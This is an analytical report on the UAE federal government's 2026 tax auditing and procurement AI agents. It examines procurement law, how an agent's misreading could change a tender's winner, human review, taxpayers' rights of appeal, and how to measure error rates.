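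The penalty also depends on which figure the FTA accepts. If auditors found an underpayment of AED 30,000 six months after the tax was due, the 15 per cent charge would be AED 4,500 and the monthly charge AED 1,800, for a total of AED 6,300. On AED 10,000, the same rates give AED 2,100, although the trader could argue that the 15 per cent charge should not apply to an error too small to need a formal disclosure. If the last AED 200,000 turns out to be a genuine export, the trader has not underpaid, but the trader has to prove that the export was genuine.

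## What the procurement agent does

The procurement agent most plausibly helps prepare purchases by drafting tender documents, searching for suppliers and setting out offers for comparison. Dubai Media Office's launch text mentions sourcing but not evaluating bids or awarding contracts, and the government has not disclosed which steps the agent works on. Even an agent that only drafts comparisons could affect who wins, because the officials who approve an award usually rely on a comparison that someone else has prepared.

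### The steps of a federal purchase

*Federal Law No. (11) of 2023 On Procurement in the Federal Government* sets the main rules, and *Cabinet Resolution No. (122) of 2024* adds the detail. Federal entities must also follow a guide that the UAE Ministry of Finance publishes only in Arabic. The ministry's page introducing the guide, *Federal Government Procurement Procedures Guide*, lists "Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence" among the principles of government procurement. Under the Cabinet resolution, procurement units are to adopt "available digital tools", a term broad enough to include an AI agent.

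The law excludes much federal spending, including defence, construction, medicines and property. Independent federal authorities may also use their own purchasing systems. An agent connected to the MoF's platform would therefore have data on only part of what the federal government buys.

Suppose a ministry wants a company to provide IT support. The department that needs the service first writes a scope of work, setting out what the company must do, by when, and how the ministry will measure its performance. An earlier MoF manual, *دليل إجراءات المشتريات الرقمية للحكومة الاتحادية*, describes this step in detail. If the project is unusual, the procurement unit can ask suppliers for information, and the department then revises the scope. An agent could draft the scope from earlier contracts and point out gaps, such as missing support hours. But a draft that borrows heavily from the current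 supplier's contract could match that company's way of working so closely that its rivals struggle to meet the requirements.

Before opening a tender, the procurement unit must check the federal catalogue, a list of goods and services at prices the MoF has already agreed with suppliers. If the catalogue has a suitable service, the ministry normally has to use it. The prices are fixed, so the ministry compares the catalogue's suppliers on technical quality. An agent could help by matching a loosely worded request to the right catalogue entry.

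If the catalogue has nothing suitable, the default is a public tender, open to any supplier whose online registration the government has accepted. In a limited tender, only companies that have passed a check of their finances, experience and technical ability can bid. The ministry can also contract directly with one supplier, but it has to justify this in writing, and poor planning is not a valid reason. Under the earlier manual, a public tender was compulsory above AED 10m, and departments could handle purchases below AED 50,000 themselves. The current guide may set different limits.

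The procurement unit also has to find suppliers. The earlier manual required it to search the supplier records and shortlist at least three companies that could do the work. This task probably best fits the word "sourcing". An agent could read each company's registered activities, past contracts and ratings much faster than a person. If it overlooked a company before a public tender, the company could still see the notice and bid. For purchases below AED 50,000, the department chose which companies to ask for quotes, so a company the agent missed might never have heard about the purchase.

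The tender notice must give the specifications, quantities, deadline and evaluation criteria with their weights. Suppliers have 15 business days to respond, which the ministry can extend to 30. They can ask questions, and the ministry must share the questions and answers with all bidders without revealing who asked. An agent could draft the answers, but if it had read all the correspondence, it would have to keep one bidder's confidential details out of its replies to the others.

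When the bids arrive, officials check that they meet the minimum requirements and score them on technical quality and cost. The criteria can include delivery time, experience, sustainability and innovation. Officials may use only the criteria and weights in the tender notice, and the same limit would apply to any software that helped them. For example, an agent should not favour a better-written proposal unless the notice made writing a criterion. An agent could flag an unusually low price by comparing it with past contracts, but the ministry must ask the bidder to explain the price before rejecting the bid.

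For purchases above a certain value, the ministry must also negotiate with the bidders. It can use a reverse auction, in which suppliers see competing offers online and submit lower prices. The procurement unit then recommends a winner, and authorized officials approve it. The ministry sends the winner a contract within ten business days, usually on a standard template that software could easily fill in.

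Finally, the ministry rates the supplier. Under the earlier manual, the system sends a reminder every year or at the end of the contract, the department fills in an evaluation form, and the procurement unit decides whether the supplier's performance was satisfactory. An agent could collect the delivery dates and complaints for this form. The law lets federal entities exclude a supplier that failed to deliver on an earlier government contract, so a mistake in the rating could harm the supplier in its next tender.

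### What "sourcing" could include

The Cabinet's resolution defines a "sourcing strategy" as a document that sets out the purchasing method, timetable, evaluation criteria and risks for a particular purchase. If the launch text uses "sourcing" in this sense, the agent helps plan purchases and may never handle bids.

The earlier manual uses "sourcing" much more broadly. Its chapter on sourcing covers gathering requirements, requests for information and proposals, negotiation, electronic auctions and the award. An agent that "streamlines sourcing procedures" in this sense could read the bids, score them and recommend a winner. Even this broad meaning excludes supplier registration, contracts, payment and supplier ratings, which the manual covers in other chapters.

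The narrower meaning is more likely. If one of the new agents scored bids, a government that wanted to show how much they could do would probably have said so. But this argument is fairly weak, since officials might have preferred not to tell suppliers that software was judging their offers.

The platform already automated some steps without AI. In the earlier manual's procedure for small purchases, the system checks whether the department has enough money, rejects the request if it does not, and issues the order once an official has approved it. Fixed rules work well for the budget check because it has a yes-or-no answer. An agent would add more where officials read and write free text, such as scopes of work, suppliers' questions and long technical proposals.

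The manual's step for updating suppliers' records also mentions Ivalua, a procurement software product, and Oracle's business software. This is evidence of which systems were behind the platform when the MoF wrote the manual, but it doesn't show who supplied the agent.

The government has not disclosed whether the agent can open submitted bids. If it cannot, its mistakes can affect who hears about a tender and what the documents require, but it cannot misread an offer. If it can, bidders can take little reassurance from the fact that the launch text does not mention evaluation, because summarizing bids is already part of evaluating them.

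### The Digital Procurement Platform's results

The MoF reports impressive results for its Digital Procurement Platform, but the platform has been running since 2021. The main figures come from Mid-East.Info's *Ministry of Finance Wins Procurement Excellence Award*, which covers a prize the ministry won in London in 2026. Most of them are similar to figures in the ministry's earlier announcements.

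| Result reported in 2026 | Earlier figure or date |
|---|---|
| Procurement cycle times cut by 75% | February 2024: 75% fewer steps for catalogue purchases |
| Catalogue purchases cut from over 60 days to under 6 minutes | February 2024: from an average of 60 days to 6 minutes |
| Savings above AED 100m in the first year | The platform started in 2021 |
| More than 17,000 suppliers | February 2025: 5,800 registered suppliers |

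The UAE Ministry of Finance was already reporting the six-minute catalogue figure in *Ministry of Finance Launches Expanded Digital Procurement Platform Catalogue* (2024), more than two years before the agent existed. The saving can be explained without AI, because the ministry's central procurement unit negotiates prices in advance and a buyer can then place an order without holding a tender. The six minutes exclude that negotiation and probably also the buyer's comparison of suppliers on technical quality.

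The 75 per cent figure is harder to interpret. In 2024 it referred to the cut in the number of steps in a catalogue purchase, from 11 to three (strictly, 73 per cent). In 2026 it referred to procurement cycle times. Cutting the steps by three quarters does not necessarily cut the time by as much, since one slow approval can take longer than all the other steps combined. The 2026 figure cannot refer to catalogue purchases alone, because going from 60 days to six minutes is a cut of more than 99.9 per cent. It may be a separate measurement across all purchases, or the 2024 figure relabelled as a cut in time.

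Mid-East.Info reports savings of more than 30 per cent of federal spending and more than AED 100m in the first year. If both figures refer to the same purchases, those purchases covered only around AED 330m of spending, a small part of the federal budget. Mid-East.Info does not explain what the ministry compared its prices with. A saving against suppliers' list prices, for instance, would be less impressive than one against what ministries had been paying.

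In February 2025 the federal registry had 5,800 suppliers, more than 300 of which sold through the catalogue, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Launches the Procurement Federal Procedures Guide* (2025). The 2026 figure is about three times as high, though the two announcements may count suppliers differently. Small and medium-sized companies' share of participation also rose from 22 to 47 per cent. Some of this increase may be due to the Cabinet's resolution, which requires federal entities to reserve 10 per cent of their annual procurement spending for small companies.

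Mid-East.Info calls the platform an "AI-powered system" that serves more than 50 federal entities, but does not explain what the AI does or mention the agent. The platform may have had AI features before May 2026, so the label is not evidence that the agent runs on the platform or produced any of these results.

If catalogue purchases really take six minutes, an agent can save little time on them. It could save more on tenders, although the rules limit how much. Bidders get at least 15 business days to prepare their offers. After the award, the ministry normally has up to ten business days to prepare the contract, the supplier has 15 to sign it and the ministry has another 15 to return its signed copy. An agent could help draft the tender, read the bids and prepare the contract faster, but it cannot make the two sides sign sooner.

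### Buying AI

The MoF also has guidelines on buying AI systems, such as a chatbot for a ministry's website. They do not apply when a ministry uses an AI agent to help it buy something else, such as office chairs.

The guidelines for AI procurement predate the agent by more than two years. In January 2024 the UAE Ministry of Finance held a workshop on them with the office of the minister of state for AI. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Finance Holds Workshop on Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Procurements* (2024), officials should first define the problem and put it to as many AI providers as possible. They should choose other technology if the responses to the tender show that it would work better. The purchase can include a proof of concept, a small trial to test whether the product works. Officials also have to check that the system complies with data protection law and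 the government's AI ethics policy.

The workshop also discussed the problem that organisations often buy AI without asking the people who will use it. Officials should therefore consult these users before completing the purchase. They can also get help from AI advisers, including more than 400 graduates of a government AI programme. An advisory committee should later check that the supplier has delivered what it promised in the contract.

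The government has not published a tender, trial or contract for the procurement agent. The lack of a public tender would not show that anyone had broken the rules, because the government may have built the agent itself, and the procurement law lets federal entities contract directly with companies that the government wholly owns. If a federal entity bought the agent from a company, it should have followed any guidelines on AI purchases in force at the time.

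A ministry might also use the agent to help choose between AI products. If one of the bidders had supplied the agent or its underlying model, the ministry would be relying on one competitor's software to assess the others. This problem is hypothetical but plausible, because a few large companies supply many of the models.

### A hypothetical tender

In the IT support example, suppose the tender notice gives technical quality a weight of 60 per cent and price a weight of 40 per cent. Each bid gets a technical score out of 100. Its price score is the lowest price divided by its own price, multiplied by 100, so the cheapest bid always gets 100. The total is:

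0.6 × technical score + 0.4 × price score

Two companies bid. Bidder A has the better technical offer, but Bidder B is AED 100,000 cheaper. The last column shows what happens if the agent misreads A's technical score as 82 when drafting the comparison.

| | Bidder A | Bidder B | Bidder A, misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 80 | 75 | 82 |
| Price (AED) | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
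| Price score | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Technical points (60%) | 48.0 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| Price points (40%) | 36.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| Total | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

B wins by one point with the correct scores, but with the misread score A wins by 0.2 points, and the ministry pays AED 100,000 more than it should have. A's technical score has to rise by only about 1.7 points to change the result. The agent could easily make such an error by misreading one sentence. For example, A might offer to respond to faults within four hours on weekdays, and the agent might take this to mean any day.

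A mistake about the price could have the same effect. If the agent overlooked an AED 30,000 set-up fee in A's offer, it would record the price as AED 970,000. A's total would rise to 85.1, and A would again win.

Real federal tenders have more inputs that an agent could get wrong. The newspaper Al Khaleej reported in August 2025 that federal procurement rules give up to 25 per cent of the evaluation to suppliers with a certificate for their contribution to the national economy. Small and medium-sized companies also get 10 per cent added to their final score. If A counted as a small company and B did not, A's total would rise from 84 to 92.4, and it would win easily. A wrong entry for company size could therefore matter far more than the two-point misreading.

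The agent can cause any of these results without having the power to award a contract. The procurement unit bases its recommendation on the comparison, and the official who approves it sees scores of 85.2 for A and 85.0 for B. The weights and sums are correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Someone would have to compare the 82 with the evaluators' score sheet or with A's offer. That would take a few minutes if the agent gave the source of each score, and much longer if it gave only the totals.

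The mistake would be harder to find if the evaluators worked from the agent's summaries of the bids. Suppose the summary of B's bid was accurate but left out its offer of weekend support, so the evaluators gave B 73 instead of 75. B's total would fall to 83.8, and A would win with its correct score of 84. The comparison would match the evaluators' score sheets, so they would have to read B's original bid to find the omission.

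## Human review and the right to challenge a decision

The UAE government does not appear to have published any rule on how officials must check the output of the tax auditing agent or the procurement agent. Most official statements about human involvement concern the national programme as a whole, or a part that covers strategy and policy. Ordinary tax and procurement law gives taxpayers and suppliers firmer protection, and it applies whether a person or a program produced the finding.

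Human review here means an official examines an agent's output and has the power to change or reject it. A clerk who forwards the agent's findings but cannot change them is not reviewing them, and neither is an auditor who approves them without reading them.

### Official statements since April

On 23 April, Sheikh Mohammed described the programme's aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office. He said today's AI models can act "without human intervention", but immediately afterwards called AI a partner "to support decisions", and he ended by saying that people come first. The announcement did not specify for which government tasks AI would make decisions and for which it would only support them.

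A week later Sheikh Maktoum, the finance minister and FTA chairman, told the authority to prepare for models that maktoum.ae describes as "self-executing and self-leading". The FTA's staff would focus on "strategic planning, oversight, and innovation". Of these statements, only this one gives tax officials a supervisory role, but "oversight" could mean reading each of an agent's findings, looking at monthly statistics about them, or supervising the tax system in general.

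On 18 May the Cabinet approved what Sheikh Mohammed called a "governance framework" for the programme, which sets out the roles of ministries and federal entities, according to Gulf Today's *UAE launches largest training programme in its history to train 80000 employees* (2026). A taxpayer could know which ministry is responsible for a task and still not know whether anyone there checks the software. The prime minister said that the national retreat would develop "the full transformation strategy" (as quoted in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). The government launched the four agents at that retreat, two days later, but the Cabinet did not approve a comprehensive strategy, which might have contained rules for reviewing the agents, until November.

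The launch text of 20 May mentions staff in its description of every agent except the tax agent. Aletihad reported that Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the programme, said at the retreat that AI frees people and does not replace them. He compared an agent to an extra team member to whom a person assigns work, but he did not say that a person checks the work afterwards.

Al Gergawi also outlined the programme's technology and data track, under Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI. The track is meant to produce approved guidelines on AI and clear procedures for adopting AI assistants. Rules on human review could naturally go in these documents, which may already exist inside the government.

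In June the FTA's director-general, Al Mulla, wrote that automated decisions under clear criteria make tax procedures fair. He had just discussed corporate tax registrations, so he may not have had audits in mind. In his account, fairness comes from applying the same criteria to everyone and does not involve an official's judgement.

The best-known statement comes from a workshop that more than 100 officials attended on 9 August. The workshop was on the programme's strategic track, which covers work such as planning, policy and forecasting. Its leading principle was "human leads, AI enables", in the English wording given by the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

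It is unclear whether this principle covers the tax and procurement agents. The workshop's seven themes include government performance and global competitiveness, but not auditing taxpayers or buying goods. But the Arabic report in Al Bayan presents the principle as a guide to the government's whole transformation with agentic AI. This broader reading seems more natural, since it would be odd for people to lead on policy but not on tax. Even then, "leads" could mean that a director sets an agent's goals without seeing any cases.

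According to the Arabic text, officials at the workshop also discussed how to list and classify the strategic tasks of federal entities and how to choose which to develop first. This classification probably helps to plan the rollout. ANI's phrase, "task classification frameworks", could also mean classifying tasks by how much an agent may do alone, but there is no sign that the classification sets levels of human control for tax audits or tenders.

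### Later statements on governance

On 10 August Al Mulla published a long article in Al Bayan on governance at the FTA, with more detail on the authority's compliance software than the launch text. The FTA has launched a platform that analyses the behaviour of 400,000 taxpayers to detect non-compliance. It also uses Dataiku, a commercial AI platform, to analyse compliance and find gaps. The FTA had 587,000 VAT registrants in April, so the first platform probably does not cover everyone. Al Mulla did not give a launch date for either system or connect them with the May agent, though an auditing agent could build on the work both do.

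The article describes controls on the FTA itself. The FTA's internal audit office fully met its 2025 targets on most of its indicators, which include whether departments act on the auditors' findings and whether reports reach senior management and the audit and risk committee. The article also stresses staff training in audit, governance and risk. Internal auditors could usefully check how the tax agent performs, but Al Mulla does not mention such a check, or a rule that an official must confirm what the software detects.

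The Ministry of Finance was still discussing controls on agentic AI at its September meeting with partners, which suggests that it had not yet settled them for its own work, including procurement. The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development discussed the programme again on 13 October. According to Al Bayan, it reviewed the connection of federal entities to FedAI and a plan to launch AI assistants in phases. The published summary does not mention human review. The council also discussed proposals for new federal tax laws, so the rules for challenging a tax decision could change.

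The November strategy was the obvious place for a general rule on human review, but none of the targets that Gokulan reports concerns it. They include halving the time that government operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. The time target could even discourage human review. If a task takes ten hours, including three for an official's final check, then to halve the total, either the agent has to cut the other seven hours to two or the official has to spend less time checking.

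### Press reports of agents working alone

Some reports attribute more autonomy to the agents than the government does. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Deploys First AI Agents to Automate Key Government Services* describes the four agents as designed to handle complex tasks "without direct human intervention". The official descriptions of the tax and procurement agents do not include this claim, and it fits poorly with their statement that the procurement agent "supports procurement teams". The claim probably comes from the April announcement, in which the prime minister was describing what AI models in general can do.

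Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) makes a broader claim, that the UAE aims to use agentic AI to "execute decisions in real time" across the federal government without human intervention. This is closer to the official position, because autonomous decision-making was one of the aims stated in April, but it combines that aim with the prime minister's separate remark about current models. The newsletter also raises the fair concern that using agents in executive decisions may test the "human leads" principle. A later issue, *UAE creates federal government AI*, contrasts the strategic track with "earlier phases focused on transactional services such as tax auditing and procurement". This description is the newsletter's own and does not settle whether the principle applies to those services.

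Officials have not claimed that the agents work alone, but this does not show that a person approves everything they produce. The National wrote in its May editorial that humans "will remain at the heart of public service", but this was the newspaper's opinion, not a government commitment.

### When a person might check

If the AI tax agent concludes that a trader has left AED 200,000 of sales out of a return, the FTA could have an auditor examine and approve the finding before issuing an assessment. It could instead issue the assessment at once and have officials check a sample of cases later, perhaps one in 20, or review the case only if the trader complains. All three options involve a human, but they protect the trader to very different degrees.

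Approval in advance is the only form of review that can stop a mistake before it harms the trader, but it also takes the most staff time. If the agent flagged 23,000 VAT returns a year, about 1 per cent of the total, reviewing them at half an hour each would take 11,500 hours, or roughly six or seven people working full-time. At two hours each, it would take about 26 people. A tax authority could manage either, but the temptation to shorten the check would grow with the number of flags.

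Reviewing a sample of cases is cheaper than reviewing every case, and it is good at finding repeated errors, such as an agent that always misreads one kind of credit note. It does little for a trader whose case is not in the sample. If officials checked one case in 20, the other 19 traders would have to find any mistakes themselves.

A review that starts with a complaint happens only if the trader notices the mistake and thinks it worth objecting to. Such reviews also tend to find only the errors that make a tax bill too high, because few people complain that theirs is too low. In procurement, a supplier that the agent leaves off a list for a small purchase may never learn that the purchase took place, and so would not know to complain.

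The table compares these kinds of review with what officials have said and what the law requires.

| Kind of review | Official statements | Tax law | Procurement law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a decision | Weak support: the procurement agent "supports" teams | Employees conduct audits, but no explicit rule on approving an agent's findings | Authorised officials approve awards |
| Sampling afterwards | No clear support | Possible through internal audit | Possible through internal audit |
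| Review on complaint | Not mentioned | A right, with deadlines | A right, through a grievance committee |

The April framework promises performance assessments, but officials could do these by sampling an agent's decisions or by measuring speed or user satisfaction. The FTA chairman's word "oversight" could describe any row of the table, so taxpayers cannot tell from it which kind of review to expect.

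### Challenging a tax assessment

Only the FTA can issue a tax assessment. The Tax Procedures Law gives this power to the authority as an institution and does not appear to require a named auditor to sign every assessment. This leaves some room for automation in simple cases, such as an estimated assessment for a company that has not filed a return. An assessment that follows an audit should at least involve an employee, since only employees can be tax auditors, but the law does not specify how closely that employee must check any software's work.

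A taxpayer who disagrees with a decision can challenge it in several steps. The deadlines below come from the Tax Procedures Law. Business days exclude weekends and public holidays.

| Step | Deadline for the taxpayer | Time for a decision | Payment needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the assessment by the FTA (optional) | 40 business days | 40 business days | None |
| Reconsideration by the FTA | 40 business days | 40 business days | None |
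| Tax Disputes Resolution Committee | 40 business days | 20 business days, plus up to 60 more | The disputed tax |
| Court | 40 business days | Not set by this law | All the tax and at least half the penalties |

The optional review covers only assessments and related penalties. Reconsideration also covers other FTA decisions, such as a refusal to register a business or pay a refund, so it would cover many of the automated decisions that Al Mulla described in June. Taxpayers must give the FTA reasons when they request either one, and the FTA must give reasons for its answer to a reconsideration request.

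The FTA handles both steps itself. If an official used the tax agent to prepare the answer, the agent could repeat its original mistake. For example, an agent that missed a trader's credit notes during the audit might miss them again when summarising the objection. The government has not said that it uses the agent for objections. If it does, a simple precaution would be to give the objection to an official who did not work on the audit and who reads the original documents.

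The Tax Disputes Resolution Committee is the first body outside the FTA to consider the case. A member of the judiciary chairs it, and the other two members are experts. A taxpayer must ask the FTA for reconsideration before going to the committee, but can still go if the FTA does not answer in time.

The taxpayer must pay the disputed tax, though not the penalties, before the committee will accept an objection. That can be hard on a small company, because an agent's mistake might leave it without that money for months even if it wins. The deadlines for the reconsideration and committee stages can total 200 business days, or about 40 working weeks, and the optional review can add another 80. Many cases will be faster, since nobody has to use the full time.

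Either the taxpayer or the FTA can then go to court if the tax and penalties come to more than AED 100,000. Otherwise, the committee's decision is final. The trader in the earlier VAT example would owe at most about AED 12,100, so that case could not go to court. With penalties at the same rate, a trader would need to have left out about AED 1.65m of sales to pass the limit. Disputes over most mistakes in small businesses' accounts would therefore probably end with the committee.

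These steps are the same when software produced the finding. The trader only has to show that the AED 200,000 invoice was for a genuine export, not that the agent malfunctioned. But because the burden of proof is on the taxpayer, a wrong finding stands if the trader has lost the shipping document. An agent makes this problem worse if it produces many more findings than auditors could by hand.

The taxpayer's right to request the documents and data behind the calculation is therefore important, but the taxpayer must make the request within 20 business days, half the time allowed for an objection. A company that waits until it is preparing its objection could lose this right.

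These protections do not cover all of an agent's work. If software wrongly selects a company for an audit, the company cannot object to the selection, and it may spend weeks producing records only to owe nothing. It would then have no assessment to challenge, and nothing would prompt anyone outside the FTA to ask why the software selected it.

### Approval and complaints in procurement

Federal procurement has a clearer rule on who decides. In February 2025 the UAE Ministry of Finance launched an updated Delegation of Authority Matrix, which sets out who can take financial and non-financial decisions in purchases across federal entities. Such a matrix is essentially a table. It lists types of decision, often by value, and the post that has the power to take each one. For instance, a department head might be able to approve a small order, while a large contract needs an undersecretary. (These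 posts are examples, and the ministry's announcement does not give the limits.)

If the matrix assigns the approval of an award to an official, the procurement agent cannot make the award unless someone changes the rules. This amounts to human review before a decision and is the strongest safeguard on either agent. It existed before the agent and does not depend on any promise about AI. However, the ministry designed the matrix to be updated as needs change, so a future version could give software more freedom over small or urgent orders. The current version already allows faster decisions in emergencies, but there is no sign that the ministry has given software more freedom.

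The matrix governs decisions but may not cover the work that comes before them. An official has to approve the winner of a tender, but may not have to approve the agent's first search for suppliers or its summary of a bid. In the earlier IT tender, the official could have followed the matrix exactly and still approved the wrong winner.

A supplier that thinks a decision was wrong can complain under the grievance procedures in the procurement guide that the ministry issued with the matrix. The guide also sets out the duties of grievance committees within federal entities. The ministry's announcement does not give time limits, so a supplier has to find them in the guide or the tender documents. Because the committees belong to the entities that do the buying, they are less independent than the Tax Disputes Resolution Committee, but they should be able to obtain the score sheets and original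 bids quickly. A supplier may also be able to ask a federal court to annul an official decision, but the winner might have started work by then.

The guide also contains other rules that could matter when an agent is involved. They cover conflicts of interest and how to report them, practices that undermine competition, and when an entity can disclose information about a supplier. For example, if one bidder had supplied the agent that compares the bids, a rival could raise this as a conflict of interest. The announcement does not mention AI in connection with these rules, and a committee would have to decide whether they cover such a case.

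A losing bidder's main difficulty is finding out what went wrong. In the IT example, the losing company knows its own offer and probably the result. Unless the ministry shares the detailed scores, the company cannot know that the agent misread its rival's offer. It could complain that the result seems wrong, but the committee would then have to find the error without knowing where to look.

### Data protection and the right to know

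Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, on the protection of personal data, lets individuals object to decisions that come from automated processing and seriously affect them, but it does not apply to the FTA or the ministries. A company covered by the law must include a person in reviewing the decision if the individual asks. The law makes exceptions, such as when the individual agreed to the processing beforehand.

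The law excludes government data and government authorities that control or process personal data. It also protects only individuals, while most corporate taxpayers and suppliers are companies. A customer who is refused a service by a private company's software may therefore have a right to ask for human review, but a shopkeeper whose tax return is flagged by an FTA system has no such right under this law. The shopkeeper can still use the tax objection procedure, which eventually leads to review by a person, but must wait for a decision before objecting and meet the deadlines.

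Taxpayers' data has other protections. Tax officials must keep it confidential, and the FTA needs an agreement before passing it to another government body. In April the Cabinet also approved a data-sharing policy for government services, under which the government collects data once and reuses it across entities, with safeguards for privacy and security. These protections limit who can see a company's records, but they don't give the company a say in whether an AI agent analyses them.

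Federal law also seems to give people no general right to know that a government body used AI in a decision. A tax assessment must give reasons for the tax, but the FTA could write that three invoices were missing from a return without adding that an agent had found them. Similarly, procurement law requires a tender notice to list the evaluation criteria, which do not include the software that helps officials apply them. A request for the data behind a tax calculation might reveal the agent's role, but only by chance.

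The UAE's 2024 charter on the development and use of AI includes transparency and human oversight, and it emphasizes the value of human judgement in correcting AI's errors. An official could cite the charter when designing a review process for the two agents, and a taxpayer could cite it in an objection. But it is a statement of principles and does not give anyone a separate right of appeal.

Telling traders that an agent was involved would help them most when the mistake is one that software tends to make. A trader who knows that a program read the credit notes might first check whether it missed a page or matched a note to the wrong invoice. Knowing this would matter less to a trader with complete records, who could use the same shipping document to challenge a finding by an auditor or an agent.

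## Accuracy, error and what can be measured

The UAE does not appear to have published any results for the tax auditing agent or the procurement agent, including figures for accuracy, audit time, tax recovered, successful objections or money saved. Similar systems abroad have a longer record, including some serious failures. That record suggests that the two most important figures for taxpayers would be how many of an agent's flags are wrong and how many of the wrong ones officials reject.

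### What the government has published

The launch text gives no figures for the promised gains. Al Bayan's summary of the September review of the programme's first phase gives no performance figures for the four agents either.

Both authorities do publish figures for other software. The UAE Ministry of Finance reported its call centre's results for the first half of 2026 and said they beat every target. The UAE Ministry of Finance (2024) reported that bots had handled 1.8 million internal transactions with more than 98 per cent accuracy and saved 39,000 hours of work. That is a saving of about 78 seconds per transaction, with up to 36,000 errors overall. The bots carry out set tasks, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of an agent that chooses its own steps, but the ministry could also report transactions handled, accuracy and hours saved for the procurement agent.

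The FTA tends to publish processing times. VAT refunds on new homes took an average of about 1 minute and 10 seconds in early 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *UAE’s Federal Tax Authority uses AI to auto-generate VAT refunds worth $1.01bn*. This figure predates the auditing agent's launch, and it does not show whether the refunded amounts were correct.

Some recent tax figures could be mistaken for results of the agent. The National's *UAE corporate tax revenue jumps by a third to Dh46.5bn in 2025* (2026) and Al Bayan's *46 مليار درهم إيرادات ضريبة القيمة المُضافة و«الانتقائية» عام 2025* (2026), which covers the FTA's annual report, both report large rises in tax revenue. Emarat Al Youm reports the number of inspection visits in the first half of 2026, and Dubai Media Incorporated reports the number of notices to businesses that had failed to register for VAT.

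| Figure | Change | Why it is not a result of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax revenue | Up a third to AED 46.5bn in 2025 | The year ended before the launch |
| VAT and excise revenue | From AED 41bn in 2024 to AED 46bn in 2025 | The year ended before the launch |
| Inspection visits | From 85,500 to 103,680 (first half of 2025 and 2026) | Visits to shops and markets, mostly before the launch |
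| VAT registration notices | From 2,845 to 3,343 (same periods) | Registration comes before any audit |

The agent existed for only six weeks of the first half of 2026. Inspection visits had also nearly doubled already, from 93,000 in 2024 to 175,500 in 2025. Inspectors on these visits look for goods such as cigarettes without a tax stamp, which is different from checking a company's accounts.

On-time compliance is the figure the government could most easily credit to the agent, because the launch text promised better compliance. The National reports that on-time compliance is growing in 2026. But it may be growing because companies are getting used to corporate tax, which only began to apply in 2023, or because the FTA sends reminders. To show that the agent had helped, the FTA would have to compare taxpayers the agent had checked with similar taxpayers it had not.

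The lack of reported errors is equally weak evidence that the agents work well. The programme's entry in the OECD-hosted incident monitor dates from April, before the agents existed. A taxpayer's first two rounds of objection can take most of a year, so a dispute over a wrong finding from the summer of 2026 might still be with the FTA.

### The November targets

The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims to cut the time government operations take by at least 50 per cent and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. Gokulan reports no baseline or method of measurement for either target. The targets apply to the federal government as a whole, so it could meet both even if the tax agent performed badly.

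The targets also differ from those that Al Gergawi announced in May. Besides the 100 per cent improvement in accuracy and quality, he wanted complex decisions to be made ten times as fast, according to Aletihad, which would cut the time they take by 90 per cent. His targets were for strategy and governance, so the difference may not mean that the government has lowered its ambitions for the same work. Without baselines, people outside the government cannot tell whether it has.

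A 90 per cent improvement in accuracy could mean either that the share of correct outputs rises by 90 per cent or that the number of errors falls by 90 per cent.

| Share correct today | Share correct rises by 90% | Errors fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 114% (impossible) | 96% |
| 80% | 152% (impossible) | 98% |
| 95% | 180.5% (impossible) | 99.5% |

The first meaning is possible only if the government currently gets at most about 53 per cent of its outputs right, which it presumably did not mean to suggest. The second is possible but would be hard to achieve. The government may instead mean a mix of quality scores, such as user satisfaction, in which case the target would be a poor measure of mistakes.

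To apply the target to tax audits, the FTA would first have to decide whether an output is a flag, a draft finding or a final tax assessment. It would then need a correct answer to compare each output with. A senior auditor could recheck a random sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing the agent's answer first. The sample would have to include returns that the agent had not flagged, or the FTA would not learn what the agent missed. The FTA would also need the same figures for audits from before May 2026.

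Progress towards the time target depends on whether it counts only the auditors' work or the whole audit. Suppose an audit takes 100 working days, of which auditors work for 40 and wait for the company's documents and answers for 60. If an agent halves the auditors' work, the audit takes 80 days. The FTA could report a 50 per cent cut in its own time, while the company would see a cut of 20 per cent. Even if an agent did all the auditors' work instantly, the audit would still take 60 days, more than half the original time.

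Early figures on audit time would probably also make the agent look faster than it is. Any audit that opened after the launch and finished by late November took about six months at most, while the difficult audits are still open. A fair comparison would follow every audit from the day it opened, including the unfinished ones.

It is also unclear who would do the measuring. At each federal entity, an internal team sets the indicators. In April Sheikh Mohammed said AI itself would "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time", according to Dubai Media Office. That could work for measuring speed, but an agent that checks its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes.

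*UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers would audit continuously. This would be the most direct check on errors in the programme, but the report comes from a small news site and does not explain how the audits would work. It links the tower to the government's secure infrastructure, but nothing shows that the tax and procurement agents run there.

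### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly wrong flags if real errors are rare. Suppose an agent checks 100,000 tax returns, of which 5 per cent contain a real error. It catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. (These rates are hypothetical. The UAE has published no such rates for its agent.)

| | Real error | No error | Total |
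|---|---|---|---|
| All returns | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |

Only about 30 per cent of the 13,500 flags are right. The agent is much better than chance at spotting an error, but correct returns outnumber incorrect ones by 19 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many wrong flags.

The effect on taxpayers depends on how well officials review the flags. If they reject 90 per cent of the wrong ones, 950 get through, and if they reject half, 4,750 do. Assuming they keep all the correct flags, about 81 per cent of the final findings are right in the first case and 46 per cent in the second. The agent is the same in both cases, so a government that published only the agent's accuracy would leave out much of what a taxpayer needs to know.

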